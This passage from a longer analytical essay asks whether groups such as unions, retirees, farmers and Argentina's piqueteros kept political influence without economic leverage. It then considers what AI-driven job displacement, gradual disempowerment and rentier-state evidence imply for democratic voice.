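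The record in Finland and Sweden is relevant to mass displacement because union density rose there as jobs disappeared. Between 1990 and 1993, unemployment rose from 3.1% to 16.5% in Finland and from 2.4% to 10.2% in Sweden. Density rose by seven points in Finland and four in Sweden because people wanted insurance. American unions could not expect the same increase, since they offer little to people out of work. The effect depended on the subsidies, though. In the financial crisis of 2008, Swedish fees rose along with unemployment, and density didn't increase.

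### Britain's unions and the Labour Party

British unions have a formal place in the Labour Party, which regularly governs. Affiliated unions hold half the votes at its annual conference and 13 of the roughly 40 seats on its National Executive Committee. They also fund it from their members' political contributions, although by 2023 Labour was raising more from companies and individuals than from unions.

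This position has survived even though British unions have lost about half their members since 1979, but its results have varied. When Tony Blair led Labour back to power in 1997, he promised to leave British law "the most restrictive on trade unions in the western world". His government introduced a national minimum wage and a legal procedure for making employers recognize a union, but it kept most of the Conservatives' limits on strikes from the 1980s.

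The next Labour government gave unions more, even though they were weaker. The Employment Rights Act became law on December 18, 2025, and at once repealed a 2023 law that let ministers require a minimum level of service during strikes. In February 2026 several other changes took effect:

- Unions must give 10 days' notice of a strike, down from 14.
- A vote to strike stays valid for 12 months, up from 6.
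- New members pay into a union's political fund unless they opt out, where previously they had to opt in.

The government planned to give union officials a new right to enter workplaces in October 2026. From January 2027, employees will have protection against unfair dismissal after six months in a job, down from two years. Labour had promised this protection from the first day of employment, but gave way in November 2025 under pressure from employers and the House of Lords. The Act also provides for a body to negotiate pay in social care.

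Strikes may have helped bring about the Act. Britain had its biggest strike wave in more than thirty years in 2022 and 2023, and a government might want to avoid another. But Labour had worked on the plan with its affiliated unions and published it in 2021, before the wave began, so the unions' link with the party better explains what went into the Act. Unions used their place in the party to win back some economic leverage, because several of the new rules make strikes easier to call.

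A simple majority in a future parliament can repeal all the laws unions won through the Labour Party, and Conservative and Reform UK politicians have promised to repeal much of this legislation. Labour's conference could also change the party's rules, but unions have half the votes there, so their place in the party is more secure than those laws.

### French agreements and the strikes of 2023

Collective agreements cover a large share of French workers because the state extends them to whole sectors. Unions gain the right to sign these agreements through votes in workplace elections, and a small levy on employers' payrolls helps fund their work. These arrangements allow unions to keep their role in bargaining with very few members.

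This gives nearly everyone standard pay terms but does little to build union organization. Kjellberg argues that unions can look redundant when the state both sets a minimum wage and extends every agreement. The state can also change the terms. In 2017 President Emmanuel Macron's government let company agreements override sector agreements on many subjects. In 2019, after unions and employers failed to agree on new rules for the unemployment insurance they run together, the government imposed stricter ones by decree.

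French unions tried to use their leverage to stop Macron's government from raising the retirement age from 62 to 64 in 2023. All the main union federations jointly called fourteen days of strikes and marches between January and June, and on the biggest day the interior ministry counted nearly 1.3 million demonstrators. Strikers disrupted trains and refineries, and garbage piled up in Paris. In 1995 a three-week transport strike had made an earlier government drop its plans for public employees' pensions. This time the government used a clause of the constitution to pass the law without a final vote in the National Assembly, and the government survived a no-confidence motion by nine votes.

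Months of strikes failed to stop the reform. Elections in 2024 then produced a parliament with no majority, and by October 2025 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, needed the Socialists' help to stay in office. Their few dozen votes gave them the leverage to demand a halt to the reform, and that December parliament suspended the rise in the retirement age until January 2028. The strikes may still have mattered, as in the American case of 1935, by making the reform risky for any party to defend in an election.

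### Public employees in the United States

American public employees have kept their unions largely because of laws that require governments to bargain with them. Wisconsin passed the first such state law in 1959. President John F. Kennedy gave federal employees limited bargaining rights by executive order in 1962, and Congress wrote those rights into law in 1978. Most federal employees still can't bargain over pay, but their unions negotiate over schedules, discipline and working conditions.

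In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican government limited bargaining for most public employees to base pay and capped the raises they could win. It also stopped collecting union dues from their paychecks and required their unions to win a vote every year to stay certified. Protesters filled the state capitol for weeks but failed to stop the changes. The share of all Wisconsin workers who belonged to a union fell from 14.2% in 2010 to 8.3% in 2015, although the right-to-work law that the state passed in 2015 may account for a little of the drop.

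Ohio passed a similar law a few weeks after Wisconsin, but Ohio's constitution lets citizens force a public vote on a new law. Unions and their allies collected over a million signatures, and that November 62% of voters rejected the law before it took effect. In 2025, after Utah's legislature banned collective bargaining by public employees, unions there gathered more than 300,000 signatures for a referendum, and legislators repealed the ban in December, before the vote.

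Wisconsin has no such referendum. It also mostly exempted police and firefighters from its law, which split its unions, while Ohio and Utah included them in theirs. Even so, the Ohio and Utah campaigns are among the clearest cases of unions defending an institution without striking. They needed volunteers, money, sympathetic voters and a legal right to force a referendum on a law by collecting signatures.

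Federal employees cannot call a referendum to defend their bargaining rights. In March 2025, President Donald Trump used the 1978 law's national security exception to end bargaining at many agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Environmental Protection Agency. The order covered roughly a million employees, and another in August added more agencies. In a summary, the White House complained that some federal unions had "declared war on President Trump's agenda". Agencies also stopped deducting dues from paychecks, and the largest federal union, the American Federation of Government Employees, soon announced that it would lay off more than half its staff.

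Two district judges blocked the March order in 2025, but appeals courts suspended both rulings, which let agencies cancel union contracts while the cases continued. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 231 to 195 to restore bargaining, with 20 Republicans in favor. The order had removed bargaining rights with only the president's signature, but the bill would also need the Senate's approval and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

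### How much leverage these unions still had

None of these unions had lost its economic leverage completely. Nordic unions have large strike funds and broad rights to strike in support of one another. Swedish unions use those rights to make reluctant companies sign agreements, so Sweden's high bargaining coverage still depends partly on the threat of strikes. French refinery workers and American teachers can also cause disruption by striking. The institutions may have lasted only because governments knew that workers could still cause such disruption.

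That objection is fair, and these cases can't rule it out. But if leverage were the main reason union institutions survived, unions that could still disrupt the economy should have kept theirs, and often they didn't. Finnish unions closed most of the country's export ports for four weeks in the spring of 2024 to stop the government's labor reforms. The government went ahead anyway, and parliament then limited political strikes to 24 hours. Swedish unions could presumably strike about as well in 2008 as in 2006, yet they lost 8% of their members because of changes to insurance fees. In Ohio, the unions won through a popular vote rather than a strike.

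Most of all, these institutions needed enough political support to outvote or outlast the people who wanted to remove them. Swedish unions lost their generous subsidies after their allies lost an election, while British unions gained new rights after an election brought their allies to power. Formal rights can outlast a loss of bargaining power, but in most of these cases a single change of government was enough to put them at risk.

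In their essay for Verfassungsblog, Bogg and Estlund are willing to replace much of the old system of labor relations, but they would vigorously defend workers' right to disrupt. They think workers would be wrong to trade that right for a better institution, because workers need some way to contest their employers' power. If nobody needed people's work, they might keep the legal right to strike but would have no use for it. They could still organize a petition like Ohio's, but unions paid for much of that campaign with money from members who were earning wages.

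## Groups with political influence but little economic leverage

Retired people can't strike, yet governments in rich democracies are wary of cutting their benefits. In 2024 Britain's new Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. Within a year, after bad local election results, it restored the payment for most of them. This suggests that people can have political influence without being needed at work. Farmers have also kept large subsidies, even though their share of the workforce has shrunk to almost nothing. The unemployed are a harder case, and of these groups they are the most like people displaced by machines.

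### Retirees and Social Security

Congress created Social Security, the American public pension, in 1935. At first it paid small amounts to a fraction of retirees, but by the 1970s it covered nearly all older Americans and kept most of them out of poverty. In the same decades, older people went from the least politically active age group to the most, according to Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*. They still vote at a higher rate than any other age group. In the Census Bureau's survey after the 2024 election, about 75% of citizens aged 65 and over said they had voted, compared with 48% of those under 25.

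Andrea Campbell, a political scientist, thinks the program itself caused much of this change. A pension, together with Medicare, gave older people the time, income and health to take part in politics. It also gave them an obvious stake in what the government did and turned them into a recognizable group that parties and lobbyists could appeal to.

Older people might vote more for other reasons, such as habit, so Campbell's evidence about income is stronger. Richer Americans do more of almost everything in politics, but *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (2002) finds the opposite when the subject is Social Security. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older people got more than 80% of their income from the program, while the richest fifth got 18%. In a 1990 survey, the higher older recipients' incomes were, the less likely they were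 to have contacted an official in the past five years to complain about their payments. Voting and donating with Social Security in mind rose with income, then fell among the affluent.

The survey included only 235 older recipients, and the estimated chance of complaining was below 6% even for the poorest, so the finding rests on very few people who complained. Some of them may have been trying to get a missing check. But the parties behaved as if poorer retirees were worth courting. In the 1996 election, they contacted low-income and high-income seniors equally often, and moderate-income seniors more often than either. Among younger people, contact rose with income.

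Retirees also had resources that their incomes don't reflect. In the 1990 survey, their average family income was about $24,000, compared with $46,000 for people aged 35 to 49, but they had smaller households and more than twice as much free time. Displaced workers would also have free time, but not necessarily a steady income.

This activity helped protect the program. In May 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed cutting benefits for early retirees and delaying the annual increase for inflation. Older people flooded Congress with letters, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the early-retirement cut, and the administration dropped the plan. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting workers put part of their Social Security taxes into private accounts, but Congress never voted on the proposal.

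Retirees didn't win every time. In 1983, when the pension fund was close to running out, Congress delayed the inflation increase by six months and began to tax the benefits of better-off recipients. The largest long-term cut, an increase in the full retirement age from 65 to 67, applied only to people who were then 45 or younger, so it didn't affect existing retirees.

Their influence may be smaller than these victories suggest, because Social Security is also popular with younger people. *Social Security Politically Untouchable*, a 1985 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that if many voters had wanted to abolish the program, some politician would have tried to win them over, and none did. Younger workers expect to retire one day, and many would otherwise have to support their parents. *Special Interests or Citizens' Rights* also disputes the idea that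 older Americans act as a single bloc. Broad support probably explains why so few in Congress defended Reagan's cuts, and the letters help explain why the plan died so quickly, but neither involved a threat to stop work.

Retirees do not have political influence everywhere, though. *Retoman la protesta en las calles* (Casado, 2026) reports that retirees marched on Argentina's Congress in July 2026 to protest pensions they called "misery". Labor unions and groups of unemployed people marched with them.

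### How AARP pays for itself

AARP is the largest organization of older Americans, with nearly 38 million members aged 50 and over. Ethel Percy Andrus, a retired school principal, founded it in 1958. It attracted early members partly by offering health insurance, which older people struggled to buy elsewhere.

Insurance still pays for much of what AARP does. AARP lets UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, sell Medicare plans under the AARP name in return for royalties. InsuranceNewsNet's *A $9 billion healthcare gorilla*, an opinion piece by a critic, puts the royalty at about 5% of premiums. At that rate, a member who pays $200 a month for a plan brings AARP $120 a year in royalties, compared with $15 to $20 in annual dues.

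AARP had about $2 billion of ordinary revenue in 2024, including $900 million from royalties and $371 million from dues, according to Paddock Post's *Executive Compensation at AARP 2024* (2026). UnitedHealthcare also made a one-time payment of $9 billion as part of a 12-year extension of its agreement with AARP.

AARP's lobbying is therefore a by-product of its business, as in Olson's theory. AARP needs members with money to spend, but unlike a union's members, they do not have to earn wages. Older Americans have that money partly because of the programs AARP defends.

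Critics have asked whether AARP can lobby impartially on Medicare while it earns so much from companies that sell to Medicare patients, as Axios reported in *UnitedHealth paid AARP $9B to sell Medicare products* (2025). People who join for insurance or discounts also may not share the organization's politics. In 1988 AARP supported a law that expanded Medicare and charged better-off retirees for it. Many of them were furious, and their opposition led Congress to repeal most of the law the next year.

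### Farmers

In 1900 about 40% of American workers worked on farms. Now little more than 1% do, compared with about 4% in the European Union. Yet the US federal government made about $10 billion in direct payments to farmers in 2024 and roughly three times that in 2025, when low crop prices and trade disputes hurt farm incomes. The European Union set aside €387 billion for farming and rural areas for 2021 to 2027, almost a third of its budget. That share has fallen from about two-thirds in the early 1980s but is still very large for so few people.

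One explanation is that the benefits of farm subsidies are concentrated and the costs are spread thinly. If $30 billion went equally to America's 1.9 million farms, each would get about $16,000, at a cost of about $90 per American. Farmers have good reason to follow the details of a farm bill, and hardly anyone else does. On this account, farmers can gain influence as their numbers fall. If half the farms closed and total subsidies stayed the same, each remaining farm would get twice as much, so its owner would have more reason to defend the subsidies, while the cost to everyone else would not change.

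In much of Africa after independence, by contrast, farmers did work that their countries couldn't do without but had little political influence. Most people farmed, yet many governments held down crop prices to keep food cheap for city dwellers. The political scientist Robert Bates argued in 1981 that small farmers were too scattered to organize, while people in the cities could riot.

Electoral geography also helps farmers in the United States. Every state has two senators, which gives thinly populated farm states extra weight. Since the 1970s, Congress has usually put farm subsidies and food aid for the poor in the same bill, so that rural and urban members vote for each other's programs. New Zealand, whose parliament has a single chamber, abolished nearly all its farm subsidies after 1984. But it was in a budget crisis, and farming was such a large part of its economy that subsidies cost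 other taxpayers a lot. New Zealand therefore fits both the argument about concentrated benefits and the one about geography.

The need for food is the explanation closest to economic leverage. Memories of wartime hunger helped persuade European governments to start supporting farming. But farmers rarely gain much by withholding food, because each one loses income while neighbors and importers keep selling. American farmers tried it in 1932 and failed largely for this reason. The need for food therefore seems to help farmers more by strengthening their case for support than by letting them threaten to cut off supply. It also can't explain all farm subsidies, since governments subsidize cotton too.

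In early 2024, European farmers caused disruption by blocking roads with tractors in several countries, and the European Commission withdrew a plan to cut pesticide use and proposed looser environmental rules. The farmers had public sympathy, which other groups that block roads often lack. Farming also tends to rank at or near the top in Gallup's surveys of how Americans view different industries.

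These explanations are compatible. Campbell adds that farmers, like retirees, take part in politics more than their income and education would predict, perhaps because they can see how much government policy affects them. But farmers are an imperfect test because they own land and businesses, and people need what they produce. Their case shows that a group can keep its influence when very few of its members are needed, but it doesn't show what happens when none are.

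### Argentina's piqueteros

In the 1990s, unemployed people in Argentina organized, which researchers had long thought was almost impossible. People who lose their jobs also lose their income and their daily contact with coworkers, many are ashamed, and most hope to find another job soon. Argentina's unemployment rate, usually 4% or 5%, roughly tripled during that decade's free-market reforms. People in remote oil towns lost their jobs after the government sold the state oil company, and in 1996 and 1997 they blocked highways with burning tires. They called themselves piqueteros, or picketers.

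*In the Shadow of the Neoliberal Reforms*, by the sociologist Juan Carlos Torre (2016), describes the roadblock as a bargaining tool. The unemployed had no output to withhold, so they blocked traffic and cleared the road in return for benefits.

Most of those benefits came from Plan Trabajar, a program that paid unemployed people for community work. Garay (2007) argues in *Social Policy and Collective Action* that the program helped create the movement. It covered only 8% of the unemployed and had no clear rules for choosing participants, so people who missed out had a shared grievance and something definite to demand. Later the government let community organizations run projects under the program, and the piqueteros' groups used places on these projects to recruit members.

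The groups also solved the free-rider problem by taking attendance at roadblocks and marches and giving priority for places to people who had turned up most often, with exceptions for hardship. Piqueteros contributed mainly time instead of the dues a union member pays.

The average number of people on the program rose from 62,000 in 1996 to 126,000 in 1997. A new government cut it to 50,000 in 2000. Groups in La Matanza, a poor district outside Buenos Aires, then blocked a national highway for six days, until officials agreed to restore the district's benefits. The economy collapsed in 2001, and the president resigned amid looting and deadly riots. The next government created a much larger program for unemployed parents, which reached two million households by the end of 2002.

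The piqueteros were not the only reason for that program, since the government also feared wider unrest. By some estimates, 90% of the places went through governors and mayors, most of them from the ruling party. But *Distributive Politics of Emergency Employment Programs in Argentina*, which compares the country's provinces from 1993 to 2002, finds that those with more social mobilization got more from employment programs. The spending may also have caused some of the mobilization, because Moscovich (2012) found that federal spending in a province led to more protests, as people learned that protesting brought money. *Buying stones*, a study of 364 national programs between 2008 and 2019, concludes that governments used discretionary welfare spending to keep order, not to win elections. This fits the idea that the unemployed got their influence more from disruption than from votes.

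The movement did not stay that strong. The economy recovered after 2003, and many members found jobs. Drivers and commuters lost patience. President Néstor Kirchner gave friendly leaders government posts, and by 2005 he was letting the others march while refusing their demands. Torre reports that from that year on, unions led more than three-quarters of the country's social conflicts. If machines had permanently taken the jobs, the movement would not have lost members to an economic recovery, but it could still have lost public sympathy.

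Argentina's present government has gone further. After President Javier Milei took office in 2023, officials ordered the police to clear roadblocks and warned people by phone message that they would lose their benefits if they joined one. The political scientist Francisco Longa describes these measures in a Política Argentina interview, *El movimiento piquetero está en una etapa de transformación y reflujo* ("The piquetero movement is in a stage of transformation and retreat," 2026). In July 2026 the government closed Volver al Trabajo ("Back to Work"), the country's largest social assistance program, according to *Fin del programa Volver al Trabajo* (Vales, 2026). Protesters tried to block the roads into the capital and clashed with security forces, but the program still ended. People who depend on a benefit have a reason to organize, and the government can threaten to withhold it if they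 protest.

### Did organizing waste the poor's best chances?

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that the American poor have won concessions through mass defiance and lost their chances by building organizations. They studied the unemployed workers' and industrial workers' movements of the Depression and the civil rights and welfare rights movements of the 1960s.

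In the early 1930s, crowds of unemployed people stopped evictions and occupied relief offices. Cities could not afford to meet their demands, and in 1933 the federal government began to pay for relief. In the 1960s, riots broke out in many cities, and more poor families applied for welfare. The number of families receiving it rose from about one million in 1965 to about three million in the early 1970s.

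Piven and Cloward thought that in both periods leaders should have kept up the disruption while officials were frightened, but the leaders signed up members instead. The Workers' Alliance, which united groups of the unemployed in the mid-1930s, turned to lobbying and faded. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which Piven and Cloward had helped to inspire, never had more than a small fraction of welfare recipients as paying members, and it went bankrupt in 1975. Poor people can't easily fund an organization, so its leaders come to rely on officials and donors, who offer money and access in return for calm and lose interest once the disruption stops.

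Critics disputed both halves of the argument. Massad objected in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that disruption can't explain the 1933 law that first promised most industrial workers the right to organize, because there were very few strikes at the time. The sociologist William Gamson had studied 53 American protest groups and found that groups with formal, centralized organizations succeeded more often, as did groups that used force. This suggests that organization and disruption can work together. The civil rights movement's boycotts, for example, relied on churches to raise money and arrange rides.

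Argentina provides evidence for both sides. In 2001 the groups in La Matanza kept a highway closed for sixteen days. An earlier blockade there had needed soup kitchens, guards, nurses and a daily assembly, which a crowd without an organization could hardly have provided. But some of the leaders Kirchner brought into government stopped protesting, much as Piven and Cloward would have predicted.

The welfare gains of the 1960s proved fragile. In 1996 Congress ended poor families' legal entitlement to cash welfare, and the number receiving it later fell by more than three-quarters. Piven and Cloward could reply that concessions to the poor last only as long as the threat that produced them. Their critics could say that a strong organization might have defended the program, as older people had defended Social Security in 1981.

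### What the influential groups had

| | Votes | Money | Program to defend | Means of disruption | Claim based on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American retirees | Many, with high turnout | Donations and AARP's royalties | Social Security and Medicare | Almost none | Strong, because they paid in while working |
| Farmers | Few, but well placed in the United States | Farm income and trade groups | Subsidies | Tractor blockades, mainly in Europe | Strong, because they still work |
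| Piqueteros | Many, but hard for their leaders to direct | Small sums from members' benefits | Workfare places | Roadblocks | Moderate, because they demanded jobs |
| American unemployed, 1930s | Many | Very little | Relief, then public jobs | Eviction protests and occupied relief offices | Moderate, because many had recently lost jobs |
| American welfare recipients, 1960s | Few, with low turnout | Mostly outside donors | Cash welfare | Sit-ins at welfare offices | Weak in the eyes of many voters |

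Retirees and farmers have kept their gains for decades, and both have money, a program to defend and a widely accepted claim to have earned its benefits. The other groups relied on disruption and won concessions quickly, but found them hard to keep once the unrest died down or a government decided to resist. Five cases can't show which of these advantages matters most, especially since the same groups tend to have several of them.

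The tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025 followed the same pattern. It gave many people over 65 a temporary extra tax deduction of up to $6,000 and added about $66 billion to farm programs over ten years. It also cut food aid for the poor by about $186 billion, partly by making more recipients prove that they work.

The claim based on past work may be the hardest advantage for displaced people to copy. President Franklin Roosevelt, whom Campbell quotes, wanted workers to pay into Social Security because their contributions would give them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. Current workers' taxes actually pay for most current pensions, but people still think of the program as insurance they have bought. Someone replaced by a machine at 50 could make a similar claim after paying taxes for 30 years, but their children could not if they never found work.

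### Borrowed leverage

All these groups lived in economies that still needed most other people's work. Borretti's argument that office workers benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and dockworkers could therefore apply to retirees and the unemployed too. If so, their influence would disappear along with everyone else's leverage.

Sometimes these groups have clearly relied on unions. During another highway blockade in La Matanza in November 2000, the government put off negotiating until several unions, led by the truck drivers, threatened a general strike. It then sent a delegate and offered food aid, school repairs and more workfare places. American retirees had similar help in the early 1960s, when unions paid for much of the National Council of Senior Citizens, which campaigned for Medicare.

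But if retirees mainly depended on unions' power to strike, they should have lost influence as that power declined. Large strikes in the United States had almost disappeared by 2005, when Bush's plan for private Social Security accounts failed. Strikes also can't explain why American farmers kept their subsidies, since other workers rarely struck on their behalf. So these groups don't seem to have needed a particular union behind them, at least once their programs were in place.

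A stronger, more general form of the objection is that elites may accept elections only because they need most people's work, in which case retirees' voting power depends on that work too. Retirees also depend on other people's work for income, since most of Social Security's revenue comes from a tax on wages. Borretti lists retirees' power as a reason why democracy might survive advanced AI, but explains it by saying that "the people with the jobs and the guns don't want chaos." If machines did the jobs and the fighting, retirees might have no such people to rely on.

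The history of retirees can't show whether citizens would keep their political influence if AI replaced human work, because every democracy that has protected retirees has also needed most of its younger adults to work. Some oil-rich states have depended much less on their citizens' work, but few of them have been democracies.

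## How displacement by AI would differ from union decline

Several writers expect advanced AI to put many governments in a similar position to oil states, with plenty of revenue and little need for their citizens' work. Union decline did not make the American government this independent of its citizens. Workers who lost their unions still had jobs and paid taxes, and the government still recruited its soldiers from among them. The union record could therefore understate how much influence citizens would lose to AI, though on some points it could overstate the loss.

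### The argument that unneeded citizens lose their voice

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe a slow process in which companies and governments replace people with machines because the machines do the work better, without any AI system suddenly seizing power. Applied to the state, the argument has four premises:

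1. Governments respond to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI and robots will eventually do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Governments will then lose much less by ignoring their citizens.
4. Votes, legal rights and protests will not be enough to make governments listen anyway.

If all four are true, citizens will lose their political voice even if elections continue.

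Kulveit and colleagues support the first premise with history. They draw on Charles Tilly, who studied how European states formed, to argue that rulers who needed taxes, soldiers and educated workers had to offer schooling and political rights in return. Dictators, too, depend on police officers and soldiers to obey them.

The usual objection to the second premise is that new technology has always created new jobs. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, replies that people displaced from physical work could move to jobs that required more thinking, but AI may leave few such jobs. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that farmers could become factory workers, but AI would also be good at the new jobs that replaced the old ones.

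Governments might lose interest in their citizens if work no longer generated much tax revenue. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling and later collects $400,000 in taxes on the extra wages the schooling makes possible. If machines push wages close to zero, the schooling no longer pays for itself, and the government needs another reason to fund it, such as pressure from voters. Governments already spend heavily on retirees and others who won't repay them, so they could keep funding schools without this financial motive.

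Carvalho expects the transition to give AI companies political power. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed benefits, so the government would have to get its money from the companies, which could ask for a say in how it was spent. The companies could also cut off AI services to a country or firm that displeased them. Carvalho compares such a cutoff to a national strike, and it would mean economic leverage had passed from workers to AI suppliers.

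Amodei shares the concern. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. If that need disappears and wealth becomes very concentrated, a small group could control government policy.

The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. Kulveit and colleagues explain how elections might continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI systems to advise them and draft their laws, and as automated police forces make protest harder. These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has observed them in a democracy that no longer needed its citizens' work. Carvalho presents democratic breakdown as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would be very bad.

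### Borretti's formula

Borretti condenses the argument into a formula:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say in government if and only if it can act together and can either use force or withhold work the state needs. Medieval peasants grew the food but were too scattered and poorly educated to act together. Soviet workers were literate and essential, but the state watched and censored their communications. Voters in modern democracies can coordinate, and they do work the state needs.

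| Group | Essential work | Force | Coordination | Prediction | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American unions around 1950 | Yes | No | Strong | Power | Considerable |
| American private-sector unions today | In some industries | No | Weaker | Little power | Reduced, but still measurable in Congress |
| American retirees | No | No | Strong | No power | Considerable |
| A fully displaced population | No | No | Uncertain | No power | Unknown |

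Retirees contradict the formula, since "if and only if" allows no exceptions. Borretti does not offer it as a complete theory of politics and could reply that it applies only to whole populations, including their retirees. But then union decline can't test it either, because the American public as a whole kept working while unions declined.

A version with degrees makes the disagreement easier to see:

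Influence = (force + work + votes) × coordination

Suppose a group's influence is the sum of its scores for force, work and votes, multiplied by its score for coordination. In an invented example, a group scores 0 for force, 2 for work, 1 for votes and 1 for coordination, so its influence is 3. If machines take over its work, its influence falls to 1, and organizing twice as well would raise it only to 2. Borretti's formula gives votes no weight of their own, so the same group would have no influence after losing its work, however well it organized. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether votes still give people influence when work and force give them none.

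### What oil states show

The closest real cases are rentier states, which depend mainly on income such as oil revenue. By the usual definition, this income comes from abroad and goes directly to the government, and only a few people help produce it.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes three ways oil income might obstruct democracy. The government can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can pay for larger security forces. And a country can grow rich on oil without the social changes, such as wider education, that often come before democracy.

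Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. Relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. The effect was stronger in poor countries. In Ross's model, an oil discovery worth $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

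Ross's results for farm exports are especially relevant to AI. Exporting food and other crops did not make countries less democratic. Ross points out that farming employs far more people than oil does and brings the government less money directly. The results could therefore reflect governments treating people better when they need people's work, but they fit the idea that easy revenue harms democracy equally well.

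These results came largely from comparing countries that may also differ in ways unrelated to oil. When Ross compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011) made the same kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy.

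*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it.

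In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian governments survive. But *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it.

Most of this research is about why dictatorships last. The argument about AI needs evidence that established democracies fail once they can do without their citizens' work, and the history of oil-producing countries provides little. Ross notes that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil in the late 1960s. It has since saved much of the revenue in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

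Norway shows that a democratic government can receive a huge oil windfall and still answer to voters. But most adult Norwegians have jobs, and oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue. Norway's example therefore doesn't show whether its democracy would survive if nobody needed those workers.

People can also live well without a political voice. In Oman, the sultan kept control of the government, but Omanis got hospitals and schools, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is therefore wrong about Oman when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar oil income per person and remained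 desperately poor. They argue that rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, as Oman's sultan did.

Essential work doesn't guarantee influence either. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners. They do most of the work, but they have no vote, and the government can deport them if they strike. Borretti's formula fits this case well, because these workers can't safely coordinate.

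The comparison with oil also depends on who collects the money from AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to obstruct democracy only when governments got the profits, so the closest parallel would be a country that taxes its AI companies heavily. Carvalho expects governments outside the United States to have trouble taxing American AI companies, which could move their profits to tax havens. Those governments would be short of money, and little of the research on rentier states applies to them.

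### Comparing union decline with displacement

| | Union decline | Displacement by AI | The union record is probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses leverage | Mainly blue-collar workers in private industry | Potentially most workers, including professionals | Too gloomy about votes |
| Other workers | Still needed | Few or none needed | Too hopeful |
| Taxes and soldiers | Still came from ordinary citizens | Could come from AI companies and machines | Too hopeful |
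| Speed | Several decades | Possibly a few years | Too hopeful about organizations, too gloomy about protest |
| Where workers go | Mostly to other needed jobs | To no job, or to one the state can do without | Too hopeful |
| Coordination | Workplaces and union halls | Cheap communication, but also cheap surveillance | Too hopeful wherever the state can watch people freely |

American union members were never a majority, so they needed allies to win elections. Displaced workers could be a majority, and many would be lawyers and managers with savings and political experience. But they might not vote together, because some would own shares in AI companies, and a displaced accountant in Boston may want different things from a displaced driver in rural Ohio.

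AI might also displace only a minority of workers for some time. Amodei worries that it will replace less skilled people first and leave them as a poorly paid or unemployed "underclass". At that stage, the political effects could be much like those of union decline, with a minority losing influence while most voters still had good jobs.

The loss of other people's leverage is harder to offset. American factory workers whose strikes no longer worked could still benefit from the leverage of truck drivers and nurses. Under full displacement, no group would have essential work to withhold on behalf of anyone else, and the whole country would be in the position of the imaginary port after its last crew had left. Predictions based on the union record would therefore clearly be too hopeful on this point.

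Governments also need people to fight for them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and most American families no longer send anyone to the military, yet their voting rights didn't shrink. But the forces still consist of people who can refuse orders. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany, and the troops and police waiting there did not attack them. A month later the Berlin Wall opened. Kulveit and colleagues point out that automated forces would remove this check. A government could also mistreat the public more with less risk to itself if its soldiers no longer had friends and relatives among them.

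Rapid displacement by AI would give organizations less time to adapt, but it might make mass protest more likely. American unions declined over decades, so they had time to shift resources into politics. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and few organizations could adapt that quickly. However, a slow decline rarely makes millions of people angry about the same thing at once. The Depression and Argentina's collapse in 2001 did, and more help for people without work soon followed.

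People might also keep working, but in jobs that give them less power over the state. Borretti discusses a forecast by the economist Alex Imas that employment will move into a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the human contact, as with therapists, fitness instructors and craft brewers. Borretti objects that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike.

That argument is convincing for podcasters but less so for nurses, teachers and childcare workers, who are also on Imas's list and whose strikes people notice quickly. If customers insist on a human, an employer can't use a machine to break the strike. These workers could therefore keep some bargaining power over pay, but they would have much less leverage over the government if the power stations, food supply and police ran without people.

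Even so, people in such jobs could organize far more easily than people with no jobs, because they would still have wages to pay dues from and coworkers to talk to. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, found that 23% of workers valued their job mainly for its social side. A guaranteed income would replace workers' pay but not the daily contact that unions relied on.

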